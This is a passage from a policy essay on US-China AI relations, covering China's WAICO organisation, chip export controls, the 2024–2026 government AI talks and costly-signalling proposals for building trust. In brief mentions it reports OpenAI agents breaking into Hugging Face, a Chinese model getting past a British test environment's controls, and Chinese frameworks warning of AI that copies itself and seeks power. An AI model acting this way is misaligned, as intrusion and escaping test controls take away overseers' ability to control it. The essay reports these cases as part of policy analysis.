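The legal case for requiring access to foreign AI technology is weak. A right to develop AI doesn't oblige any particular company or country to sell the technology needed to do so, just as a right to develop medicines doesn't entitle a country to someone else's factory. The UN resolution is not binding, and the United States has not joined WAICO. World trade rules also allow governments to restrict trade for security reasons, within limits, and China cites security to justify its own controls on rare earths.

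China's interests also differ from those of most developing countries. China wants the best chips, while Togo needs reliable electricity, cheap connections and trained engineers, which no change in American chip rules would provide. Yet Washington has sometimes brought their interests closer together. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited how many chips most countries could buy. The rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil and Indonesia, both founding members of WAICO, which gives them their own reasons to listen to China's complaints about controls.

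Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, WAICO does not require its members to accept restraint in return for technology. Restraint matters most for the United States and China, and training Tanzanian officials does not restrain either country. If Beijing delayed limits on dangerous models until poorer countries had caught up, everyone would face the risk in the meantime, and the poorer countries would be the least able to deal with an accident.

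### Principle, defence or market

The developmental principle has a long history in Chinese diplomacy. Beijing made a similar argument about the climate for decades, and Xi launched a Global Development Initiative in 2021, a year before the first major chip controls, so the principle is unlikely to be only a reply to American AI policy. A country can also believe that a few companies should not control a technology everyone will use without being a victim of containment. Guterres, who was not speaking for Beijing, told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

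The opposition to "unilateral coercive measures" is harder to explain without Chinese concern about containment. Opposing such measures does not help a country that lacks engineers, but it addresses a Chinese complaint exactly. Still, China has been less hostile to Washington than this suggests. In November 2026 the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The invitation carried little risk for Beijing, since Trump was very unlikely to accept, and it let Beijing say that it had not excluded the United States.

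China's pursuit of influence and markets best explains WAICO's design. CGTN reported that when China proposed the organisation in 2025, it already wanted a platform for matching supply with demand and coordinating members' rules and standards. China would be the largest supplier. Analysts at CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, see WAICO as competing directly with Europe for influence, and they worry about Serbia's membership. They also call China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far. CEIAS analyst Veronika Blablová suggests that it may be a mistake to start by treating WAICO mainly as a body for setting norms.

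China's help can be useful to other countries even if China also wants to sell them its technology. The US government likewise wants other countries to use American chips and models, and buyers gain when two suppliers compete. *China's WAICO Initiative*, published by the Turkish think tank ANKASAM, argues that WAICO could become less one-sided as more countries join.

The three interpretations lead to different predictions. If development is the main purpose, WAICO should be willing to help a member buy an Indian or French system when that suits it better. If China is mainly responding to containment, its interest should fade when Washington relaxes the chip controls. Its interest did not fade in 2026 after Washington allowed H200 sales, though many other controls remained. If markets come first, the money should go to projects that use Chinese clouds and models. WAICO has not yet done enough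 to test the first or last prediction. For now, it seems most likely that Beijing believes in the principle and has also found it useful.

### What has reached developing countries

China began with training. It held an AI workshop in Shanghai in September 2024 for officials and others from nearly 40 countries, and more courses followed. At the 2026 conference it offered 5,000 training places for developing countries, according to Tsinghua University (2026). That would average fewer than 40 places per country across some 130 countries. The figure also doesn't show how many people will complete a course, or whether the training will lead to practical results such as a working hospital system. CGTN's *World AI Conference* reports that Fudan University has started a programme for visiting scholars from the Global South.

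Open models are a much larger contribution, because local developers can adapt them to their own languages without paying. Microsoft, which sells competing services, estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek was two to four times as widely used in Africa as in other regions. But companies released these models largely for commercial reasons, and had begun doing so before WAICO existed. The practice became a diplomatic promise in July 2026, when, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026), an official said that China would provide "open-source, high-performance large models to the world".

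Many poorer countries lack computing power more than anything else, and there is little public evidence that China has given much of it away. American export controls are partly responsible, because they leave Chinese developers short of advanced chips, and Beijing would have to take chips from its own companies to supply anyone else. The controls therefore give China a grievance that developing countries may share, but they also limit what China can do for those countries.

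Recipients have generally been polite, and some enthusiastic. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI, Xinhua reports. An Asian diplomat was more detached, telling Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" left behind in AI. The diplomat did say China had been making inroads in South-East Asia through training and other help. Most developing countries have not signed the agreement, and they can attend the conference and download the models without joining.

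At a WAICO meeting in Beijing, Iran's representatives went beyond training and asked for affordable access to computing power and models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. They also attacked unilateral sanctions, proposed a department for AI ethics, and blamed the American and Israeli militaries' use of AI for the deaths of 168 pupils at an Iranian school. The complaint about military AI falls outside WAICO's civilian remit, which also keeps China's own military AI off the agenda. For a country under heavy sanctions, claiming a right to develop AI is mostly a way to argue against sanctions. If members like Iran lead WAICO's discussions, Washington will find it easier to dismiss the organization as a group of American adversaries.

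### When access spreads danger

Giving everyone access to AI can give it to people who would use it to make a pathogen or attack a hospital's computers. The danger depends on what a country receives.

| Form of access | What the recipient can do | Main safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing methods | Regulate AI and check models | Small, unless the tests reveal dangerous details |
| Use of a frontier model over the internet | Use it under the supplier's safeguards | Users may get round the safeguards, but the supplier can cut them off |
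| Weights of a modest model | Run it locally and adapt it | Limited by what the model can do |
| Weights of a frontier model | The same, and remove its safeguards | Nobody can recall the copies |
| A very large computing cluster | Train new frontier models | One more developer to supervise |

Most capacity building falls into the safer categories. A crop disease model for Ethiopia or a course for Pakistani regulators does not make a catastrophe more likely, and Western governments that opposed such help on safety grounds would deserve the suspicion they met. Sharing the weights of the most capable models is riskier, and a promise to share "high-performance" models with the world could include them.

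Fu Ying and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued about open-source AI in Paris in February 2025, the BBC reported. Fu said that open-source development was the best way to make sure AI did no harm, because outsiders could see what was wrong and fix it. She said the secrecy of American companies made people nervous. Bengio agreed that DeepSeek's openness made its problems easier to find than ChatGPT's, but warned that openness also let criminals misuse a powerful model.

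Fu's argument works well for ordinary software, where someone finds a flaw and users install the fix. It works much less well for a model that can explain how to make a weapon, because a person who downloaded the model for that purpose won't install the fix.

Chinese writers make a better argument when they reply that unequal access is also dangerous, as Li Yan did in complaining about the limited release of Mythos. That danger is a good reason to share fixes, testing methods and supervised access, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the weights of a model that can break into banks.

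Chinese officials seem to accept part of the objection. Their AI safety framework of September 2025 listed the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among AI's risks, and the draft export ban of October 2026 is further evidence of this. But the draft also covers leading language models, and only three months earlier an official had promised to provide high-performance models to the world. If Beijing adopts it in that form, Brazil and Indonesia could ask China the same question about fairness that China asks the United States.

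## How the suspicion shapes China's conduct in AI talks

Chinese officials have been more willing to talk to Washington about AI than editorials in state newspapers suggest. Since 2024 they have agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, and that the two governments should hold a dialogue on AI and need a channel for reporting incidents. They have not agreed to slow down Chinese developers, and they still object to American chip controls. Suspicion of containment explains part of this pattern, but Beijing had other reasons for much of what it did.

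### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that the science and industry ministries, the planning commission and the internet regulator played supporting roles. It argues that China saw the talks largely as a way to steady relations with Washington, much like earlier climate talks, whereas the Americans wanted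 a specialised forum for managing risk.

At the meeting, the Americans also complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Suspicion of containment explains the Chinese objection, but not why China attended nineteen months after the first broad chip controls. If Geopolitechs is right, Chinese officials could take part without deciding whether the Americans' worries about AI were sincere.

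In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suspicion of containment gave China little reason to refuse, because the promise applied equally to both countries, took no computing power from China and did not change which country led in technology. It also required little of either government, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. China's acceptance therefore shows only that it will endorse an equal rule when it gives up almost nothing by doing so.

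The Geneva channel ended with the change of American president, as did the State Department post whose holder had helped to lead it, according to Asia Society. Chinese suspicion is therefore a poor explanation for the following two years without official talks.

### How the talks restarted

When Xi met Donald Trump in South Korea in October 2025, he named AI as one area where the two countries could work together, alongside telecom fraud and infectious diseases. It was unclear how the White House responded, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025). By then Washington had dropped most of its official language about AI safety. Xi would hardly have proposed such talks if he thought they were an American way to restrain China, especially after the Americans had stopped asking for them.

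Trump and Xi agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry announced it a few days later, saying that the two leading AI powers needed to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined the presidential plane during a refuelling stop in Alaska, observers looked for signals about chip export controls, according to Fudan University, but Guo did not make the dialogue conditional on chips.

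Officials reportedly planned the first talks dedicated to AI for mid-September. On 20 September they discussed AI in New York, but as part of trade negotiations between Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Xinhua's report, which China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), gave AI one sentence at the end. Bessent apparently thought AI mattered more. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he concentrated that weekend on creating an incident channel.

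Trump and Xi approved the channel in Washington a few days later. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed it. The White House also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interprets that exchange as the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Berkowitz points out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other.

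### The argument over "super intelligence"

The two governments used different names for the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, and the White House said both countries had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. It called the new talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Three days later, Guo called them the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Reuters reported a more polite Chinese response, which said that Beijing valued Washington's use of the term.

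Guo announced talks on "artificial intelligence" in May, before Trump began using the term "superintelligence", and he kept the original name afterwards. Chinese scholars of discourse power think a foreign government's name for a subject always matters, and they could find reason to object to Trump's. "Superintelligence" normally means a system far more capable than any human. Talks confined to such systems would concentrate on the kind of AI that American labs are closest to building, and might neglect the cheaper, more ordinary AI that China wants to spread. However, nobody in Beijing is known to have made this objection, and a simpler explanation is that Guo kept the name he was already using.

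Trump later said that Xi liked the phrase "super intelligence" too. Xi may have praised it in private out of politeness, without wanting his ministries to adopt it.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The November meeting reportedly produced several understandings on AI, but no published text sets them out. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a summary by a financial news site, says the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety but gives no details. Trump's remarks to reporters the next day are better evidence. He said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would be or when officials would negotiate them.

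Bessent was more specific about weapons, saying that both presidents agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it leaves open what counts as a major action, and whether a human who approves a machine's target list in a few seconds counts as involved.

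The Chinese account was broader than Bessent's. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Xinhua report that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version but does not confirm the military promise. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese government also promised more cooperation on AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the White House had still not published its own account a day after the meeting. Until one of the governments publishes a text, the main evidence for the military understanding is a television interview with Bessent.

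In the same interview, Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no contradiction between competing with China and promising to involve humans in military operations, because he thought the two were unrelated. A Chinese official could agree with him about the promise and still take his remark about the lead to mean that the US wants to contain China.

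### Accepting the danger and refusing the remedy

On 14 September, the day Guo condemned "fearmongering", China released the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it under the guidance of the internet regulator. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement and that people may fail to foresee or control the technology's speed and direction. The framework also calls for work on shared international principles for catastrophic AI risk.

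The shared date was probably a coincidence. The regulator presented the framework at the opening of China's annual Cybersecurity Week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), and the two earlier versions had also appeared in September. Chinese officials had not got the idea of this danger from that month's American warnings either. The 2024 version already said future AI might copy itself and seek power, and the 2025 version described a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

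The new framework lists American-style export controls among the risks of AI. Its section on computing facilities covers the risks of faulty chips, hidden back doors and stolen model weights. According to the same section, certain countries are using technological monopolies and export controls to put up barriers to development and maliciously cut the global AI supply chain. The 2024 version contained a similar complaint.

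This trade complaint looks less out of place in Chinese than in English, because the word *anquan* covers both the risk that an AI system escapes control and the risk that a factory cannot get parts. By this definition, Dario Amodei's plan to slow down AI while tightening chip controls would reduce one safety risk by increasing another. Chinese officials can therefore consistently accept his warning about self-improvement and reject his plan.

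The framework also gives top priority to promoting innovation and development. That priority would make Chinese officials reluctant to slow AI development even if the United States did not restrict chip sales to China.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, took a similar position in an essay published on 13 September in the internet regulator's magazine. He warned that AI was making cyberattacks easier and could influence the outcome of battles. He wrote that China firmly opposed "hegemonism and technological barriers", according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that Chen said countries ahead in AI might invoke national security to control technology and monopolise standards. He did not mention the American calls for a slowdown.

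But Chen and Amodei fear rather different things. Chen worried most that "hostile forces" would use fake videos and automated accounts to turn the public against the Communist Party. He also feared that foreign spies would use AI to collect Chinese data, and he named American models as a danger to Chinese networks. He wanted a government platform to monitor AI risks, new laws, and more research on chips and basic software. In the translation in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen treats innovation as the main driving force and security as the minimum requirement.

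Amodei combined a proposal that would slow down American AI companies with demands for a lasting American lead, and the state newspapers attacked the whole package. Beijing might have welcomed the slowdown if Chen's fear of American models had decided Chinese policy. The Foreign Ministry never responded separately to the pacing proposal. On 15 September, Guo said countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", and that no single country or enterprise could find effective solutions alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). His statement is compatible with a slowdown that China helps to design, but doesn't promise one.

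### The Chinese case for talking

Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet, told the People's Daily in July that loss of control was AI's most worrying risk. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue did not answer directly (translation by Pekingnology, 2026). He described a stage at which AI improves itself without human engineers and nobody can know how capable it might become, and said this stage "must be avoided". His position gives Americans who want a ban on fully automated AI research a strong opening. But Xue also said there was little reason to expect more from the United States at present, which in his view makes China's leadership more important.

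Xiao Qian, who supports the lock-in claim, makes a more practical case for talks with Washington in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao argues that a faulty AI system could start a crisis by accidentally attacking another country's computers. That country's government might think the attack was deliberate and retaliate before anyone had worked out what had happened. Xiao therefore wants the two governments to name emergency contacts.

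The contacts would need to know whom to call. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies and universities understand frontier AI best, while governments have the power to act in a crisis. In July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with a Chinese open-weight model because more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got past the controls of a British government test environment. A channel between two foreign ministries would help little in either case unless engineers could join the call.

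Xiao also criticises Beijing for requesting technical talks without publishing an agenda, which leaves Americans to decide much of what the talks are about. If Chinese officials fear American discourse power, keeping their own aims vague seems counterproductive. She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue. Five days after her article appeared, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, and in November Washington restricted rented computing power three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

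Other Tsinghua scholars also prefer modest goals. One, quoted in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". She suggests exchanges on testing, agreement on terms, and joint or parallel exercises in which officials rehearse an AI emergency.

### Which proposals China has accepted

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Chinese response by late 2026 |
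|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Both countries equally | Agreed in November 2024 |
| Incident channel | Both equally | Agreed in September 2026 |
| Human involvement in major military actions | Both equally | Agreed, according to Bessent; the Chinese account is more general |
| Exchange of testing practice | Both, lightly | Favoured by scholars and consistent with official plans, but no announced agreement |
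| Pacing of frontier models | Both, on terms drafted by Americans | Rejected by state newspapers; no separate answer from the Foreign Ministry |
| Limits on chips, rented computing power and distillation | China | Rejected |
| Equal limits on computing power | The United States first, if the ceiling is high enough | No known official answer |
| Foreign inspectors inside AI companies | Both | No known official answer, but not part of China's own system |

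The evidence is weaker on testing than on incidents. China's 2025 action plan called for platforms on which countries could recognise each other's safety assessments, which would require some exchange of methods. Bessent has suggested that future talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and criminals. Neither government has announced that its testers will meet.

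The proposals China accepted set equal terms, but they also required little sacrifice, so it is impossible to tell from the record which mattered more. China has not yet had to answer an official American proposal that set equal terms and required a large sacrifice.

China oversees AI companies through duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, rather than the independent monitors inside companies that Anthropic advocates, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Chinese companies are therefore used to official scrutiny, but the security ministry worries about foreigners collecting data and would probably be warier of foreign inspectors. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, reads Chen's essay as a warning that Beijing will never trade data sovereignty or political security for a safety agreement,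 according to Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă*.

### Taiwan, trade and other explanations

Disputes over Taiwan can interrupt talks. In July 2024 China suspended arms control discussions with Washington because of American arms sales to the island, but four months later Xi joined Biden in a statement on AI and nuclear weapons. Before the September 2026 summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, expected Xi to press Trump for closer agreement on Taiwan. The leaders approved the incident channel without announcing any concession on the island. A private bargain is possible, since The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals* notes that the White House left Taiwan out of its May fact sheet, although the island had reportedly featured prominently in the talks. Anger over Taiwan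 might explain why China refuses to meet, but not why it accepts an incident channel and rejects pacing.

Trade better explains the timing and tone of the talks. Beijing promised more cooperation on AI within days of the November restrictions. If it were withholding cooperation to win concessions on chips, it should have become less cooperative. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to stop the "spiral" of export controls and that Trump was Xi's best option. On this view, Chinese officials use AI cooperation to keep Trump friendly. That could explain why they were warm in Shenzhen even if they suspected his officials of trying to contain China, and why they accepted understandings with so little detail.

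Bureaucratic caution may explain China's conduct in Geneva, where it sent diplomats to meet American technical experts, but it explains less well its conduct in New York, where a vice-premier led the Chinese side. Cautious officials would also tend to be vague about everything, whereas China has been quite clear that it rejects chip controls. Trump's way of making agreements may have contributed as much to the lack of detail on guardrails as the caution of Chinese officials.

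Secrecy is the best explanation for any Chinese resistance to inspection, since Beijing would have reason to keep foreigners away from its most advanced models even if America had no chip controls. Proposing inspectors from a neutral or UN body would be one way to distinguish secrecy from suspicion of the West. If Chinese officials objected to them as strongly as to American inspectors, secrecy would be the main reason. China admitted international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it does not reject them in every case.

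The fear of being locked into second place and the wish to catch up are the hardest motives to distinguish, because both give China a reason to resist chip controls and a halt that preserves the present gap. Proposing an equal ceiling on computing power would reveal more. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has sixteen times as much computing power as China. If both countries halved what they had, that ratio would stay the same. If both instead accepted a ceiling at half the present American level, the United States would have to cut back, while China, at that ratio, could still grow eightfold.

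Such a ceiling should appeal to China if it fears only permanent second place or wants only to catch up with the United States. If Beijing refused it even with light verification, the likelier explanations would be that it hoped to overtake the United States or that it would not accept any limit on AI's economic benefits. No American government has offered China this choice.

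## Designing risk-reduction proposals that Chinese counterparts could trust

A safety proposal will change minds in Beijing only if a government trying to contain China would have been unlikely to make it. An American negotiator cannot calm Chinese suspicion by saying that the proposal is not meant to hold China back, because someone who did mean to hold China back would say the same.

A state can show that it is sincere by sending a costly signal, which an insincere state would be less willing to send. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can tie their own hands with a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) finds that trustworthy states that mistrust each other can use costly signals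 to reassure each other, if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for cooperation. Mikhail Gorbachev took such a risk in December 1988, when he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A Soviet leader planning an attack would have wanted to keep those forces.

### How an offer changes a belief

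Suppose a Chinese negotiator thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that their American counterpart is a "container", someone who wants the agreement to hold China back. Otherwise the American is "sincere", meaning only that containment is not the aim. A container may also truly fear AI, as Amodei's essays show. All the numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has measured these beliefs.

The American now makes an offer that 20 per cent of containers would make and 60 per cent of sincere proposers would make. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the American is a container falls to

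(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.14 / 0.32 ≈ 44 per cent.

A second, independent offer of the same kind lowers it to about 21 per cent.

Whether the negotiator should accept depends on the stakes. If China gains 2 from an agreement with a sincere partner and loses 3 from one with a partner seeking to contain it, the agreement's expected value is 2(1 − p) − 3p, or 2 − 5p, where p is the chance that the partner seeks containment. That is positive only when p is below 40 per cent, so the negotiator needs two offers to justify accepting.

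| What the negotiator has seen | Chance of a container | Accept? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 70% | No |
| One offer | 44% | No |
| Two independent offers | 21% | Yes |
| Two offers, then a hostile act that containers are three times as likely to commit | 44% | No |

If both types are equally likely to make an offer, it leaves the figure at 70 per cent, however expensive it is. The United States could spend billions on laboratories for testing AI, and this would show that it took the danger seriously, but a government that wanted to contain China and also feared AI would build them too. Joint declarations that AI should benefit humanity have the same defect and cost nothing.

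The second offer also has to be independent of the first. A patient proposer who wants to contain China and has made one concession to win trust might well make another. If that proposer is now as likely as a sincere one to make the second offer, the chance stays at 44 per cent. It helps if each offer would require someone seeking containment to give up something different, or if different people have to approve each offer, such as the president and then Congress.

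Experiments give this theory some support. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports a laboratory test of Kydd's model, in which signals had effects in the direction he predicted. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek added two kinds of cost to Fearon's two: instalment costs, which the sender keeps incurring over time, and reducible costs, which the sender incurs at once but can recover later. All four made signals more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low. The Georgetown think tank CSET has applied the four to AI. Its examples of instalment costs include continuing to verify AI systems and tracking the chips in data centres. Such costs seem the most promising for reassuring Beijing, because a state trying to contain China would have to keep bearing them.

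### When a sincere partner is not enough

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They find two problems with simple signals. A sacrifice that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. A country's intentions can also change, either because new leaders take over or because power changes the current ones.

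In the example above, a possible change of leaders can reverse the negotiator's decision. Suppose the negotiator has seen two good offers and puts the chance of a container at 21 per cent, but also sees a 30 per cent chance that a sincere administration will give way to a containing one before the agreement brings its benefits. The chance of ending up with a container is then 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.3, or about 45 per cent, and the negotiator should refuse again. Chinese officials have reason to think this way, since Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office and the Geneva talks lapsed with the change of president.

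Public promises may not solve this. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. They think reassurance is very hard if everyone is certain that America alone will gain overwhelming power, but more feasible if rivals are unsure that such power is possible or that America would abuse it. In late 2026, China is several months behind and catching up, which is closer to the easier case.

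A partner's sincerity also doesn't answer the claim that the terms would lock China into second place. If they would, and China loses 3 as a result, the gain of 2 from a sincere partner becomes a net loss of 1, and China should refuse even a partner it trusts completely. A proposal therefore needs acceptable terms as well as a sincere motive.

### Equal duties and limits that expire

Accepting binding limits on one's own side is the most direct way to make an offer that a government trying to contain China would avoid. For example, mandatory outside testing before release would usually delay American companies first, and they would lose sales while they waited. An American president who opposes global regulation would also have to agree to the requirement.

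A rule that applies to every country can still favor one of them. If a treaty banned training any model larger than the largest in existence, one American company would already own that model. The drafters would need to work out what each country could do the day after signing, as well as compare the clauses.

The United States and China have accepted the same obligations only where these required little sacrifice or nobody could verify compliance. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. No agreement between them yet places equal obligations on developers of frontier models.

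A proposal can avoid locking in America's lead by using absolute limits, such as the equal ceiling on computing power, and by giving each limit an expiry date. A proposer who wants two years for safety work loses little by asking for only two years, while one who wants to contain China would want the limit to last. An expiry date also reduces what China would lose if the proposer proved untrustworthy.

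The drawback of an expiring limit is that it may lapse just when the models become most dangerous. The last US-Russian treaty on strategic weapons expired without a successor, and a limit on AI could too. Companies might also stockpile chips and prepare large training runs to start as soon as the limit ends. Expiring limits on frontier AI are still only an idea.

### Chips inside the deal or outside it

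Negotiators could keep safety talks separate from export controls. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, wants the two countries to "decouple the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities". The governments could then agree to warn each other about an escaped AI agent without first settling the chip dispute. In practice, both have kept the issues separate since May 2026, and they continued to do so after November's restrictions on rented computing power.

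Keeping safety proposals separate from export controls works less well as the proposals become more ambitious. Incident reports don't involve chips, but a limit on computing power restricts how developers use them, and China could hardly discuss such a limit while ignoring US restrictions on its chip supply. The timing of new controls also matters because each one gives China new evidence about US motives. Xiao therefore asks both governments to avoid new restrictions just before they meet.

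Alternatively, Washington could openly link export controls to safety by naming the controls it would relax and the safety measures it wanted in return. For example, it could license chips for Chinese data centres that accepted monitoring. Such an offer would be a strong signal that containment was not the goal, because a government trying to contain China would be very reluctant to make it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty includes a similar exchange, in which states that forgo nuclear weapons get access to civilian nuclear technology.

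Such a deal could badly hurt the United States, which can't recall chips once they are in China. Washington could limit the damage by dividing the chips into four equal shipments and sending each only after the monitors had reported on the previous one, so that it risked a quarter of them at a time. The offer may also be losing its appeal. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China built its own chip industry, Reuters reported. If so, Washington would have to offer better chips, which would be riskier, or something else.

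American governments have already traded chip licences for revenue and trade concessions, but none has publicly offered them for verified safety measures.

### Who drafts the text, and where

If Chinese experts are invited only to comment on a finished draft, its author still decides the categories, which is the central complaint about discourse power. Joint drafting would give Chinese experts a say in what counts as a dangerous capability, but it would take longer and the result might be vague.

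Dialogue between Chinese and Western researchers can produce specific recommendations. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023, participants agreed that leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Their 2024 statement warned of catastrophic or existential risks "within our lifetimes". But the people who sign such statements cannot make companies spend more on safety.

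Government drafters could build on existing work. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares more than 40 policy and company documents to find where the two countries' approaches overlap. Similar wording can mislead, though, particularly because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. The Tsinghua-Brookings dialogue has produced three reports on AI terminology, which could prevent an agreement that each country interprets differently.

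Chinese counterparts can also infer intent from the choice of forum. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, writes that institutions may influence states by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals. A state trying to contain China would prefer to work among allies, so taking a proposal to the United Nations would be evidence against containment. But the UN is slow and cannot keep secrets. Bilateral talks are faster but exclude all other countries. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, says that cooperation is not meant to create a "G2" that runs the world.

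Sun's proposal for nuclear weapons suggests a way to combine the forums. China and the United States would first persuade Britain, France and Russia to accept human control over nuclear decisions, then take the principle to the UN. The same sequence might work for a rule on frontier models, if later participants could still change the rule. Governments have tried nearly every kind of forum since 2023, but they have not yet taken a detailed AI safety rule from bilateral talks to the UN.

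### Why small steps come first

In the example, China should accept an agreement only if the chance of a container is below

gain / (gain + loss).

If an arrangement offers China a gain of 2 when its partner is sincere and a loss of 3 when the partner is trying to contain it, China should accept only if it puts the chance of containment below 40 per cent. For a more modest arrangement, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.2, the limit rises to 1/1.2, or 83 per cent, so even a negotiator who puts that chance at 70 per cent should accept. Beijing could therefore agree to the existing incident channel without trusting Washington very much.

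The channel's existence reveals little about American motives, since an American government trying to contain China would also have agreed to it. China would have better evidence if the United States used the channel to promptly report an embarrassing accident at one of its own labs.

Xiao has the most developed Chinese list of first steps. To prevent misuse by criminals and terrorists, she suggests naming types of critical infrastructure to protect and drawing up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. For failures of frontier models, she wants a joint technical working group that meets regularly to compare testing methods, incident reports and release practices. She thinks protecting children and helping displaced workers may be the least sensitive subjects and so the easiest way to show goodwill. In *Beyond the AI Race*, she also proposes joint or parallel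 exercises in which officials practice responding to an AI failure that looks like an attack.

Agreeing to talks on child protection would be weak evidence of good faith, because hardly anyone would refuse them. A negative list would be stronger evidence if it ruled out something that American agencies want to do, such as planting AI agents in Chinese power grids, but it would also be much harder to agree on and verify. Xiao's steps remain proposals, apart from an exchange of views on some of these subjects.

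Small steps can also replace larger ones. Diplomats may meet about terminology for ten years while the models become more dangerous. A deadline for the working group to produce a shared test or admit failure would make this easier to notice.

### What unofficial talks can do

Track 2 talks continued during the two years without official dialogue. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) reports that scientists and policy experts discussed loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and confidence-building measures. Xiao writes that many experts in both countries share similar worries despite their political differences. She has seen the talks herself, though the people who attend them are more likely than their colleagues to believe in cooperation.

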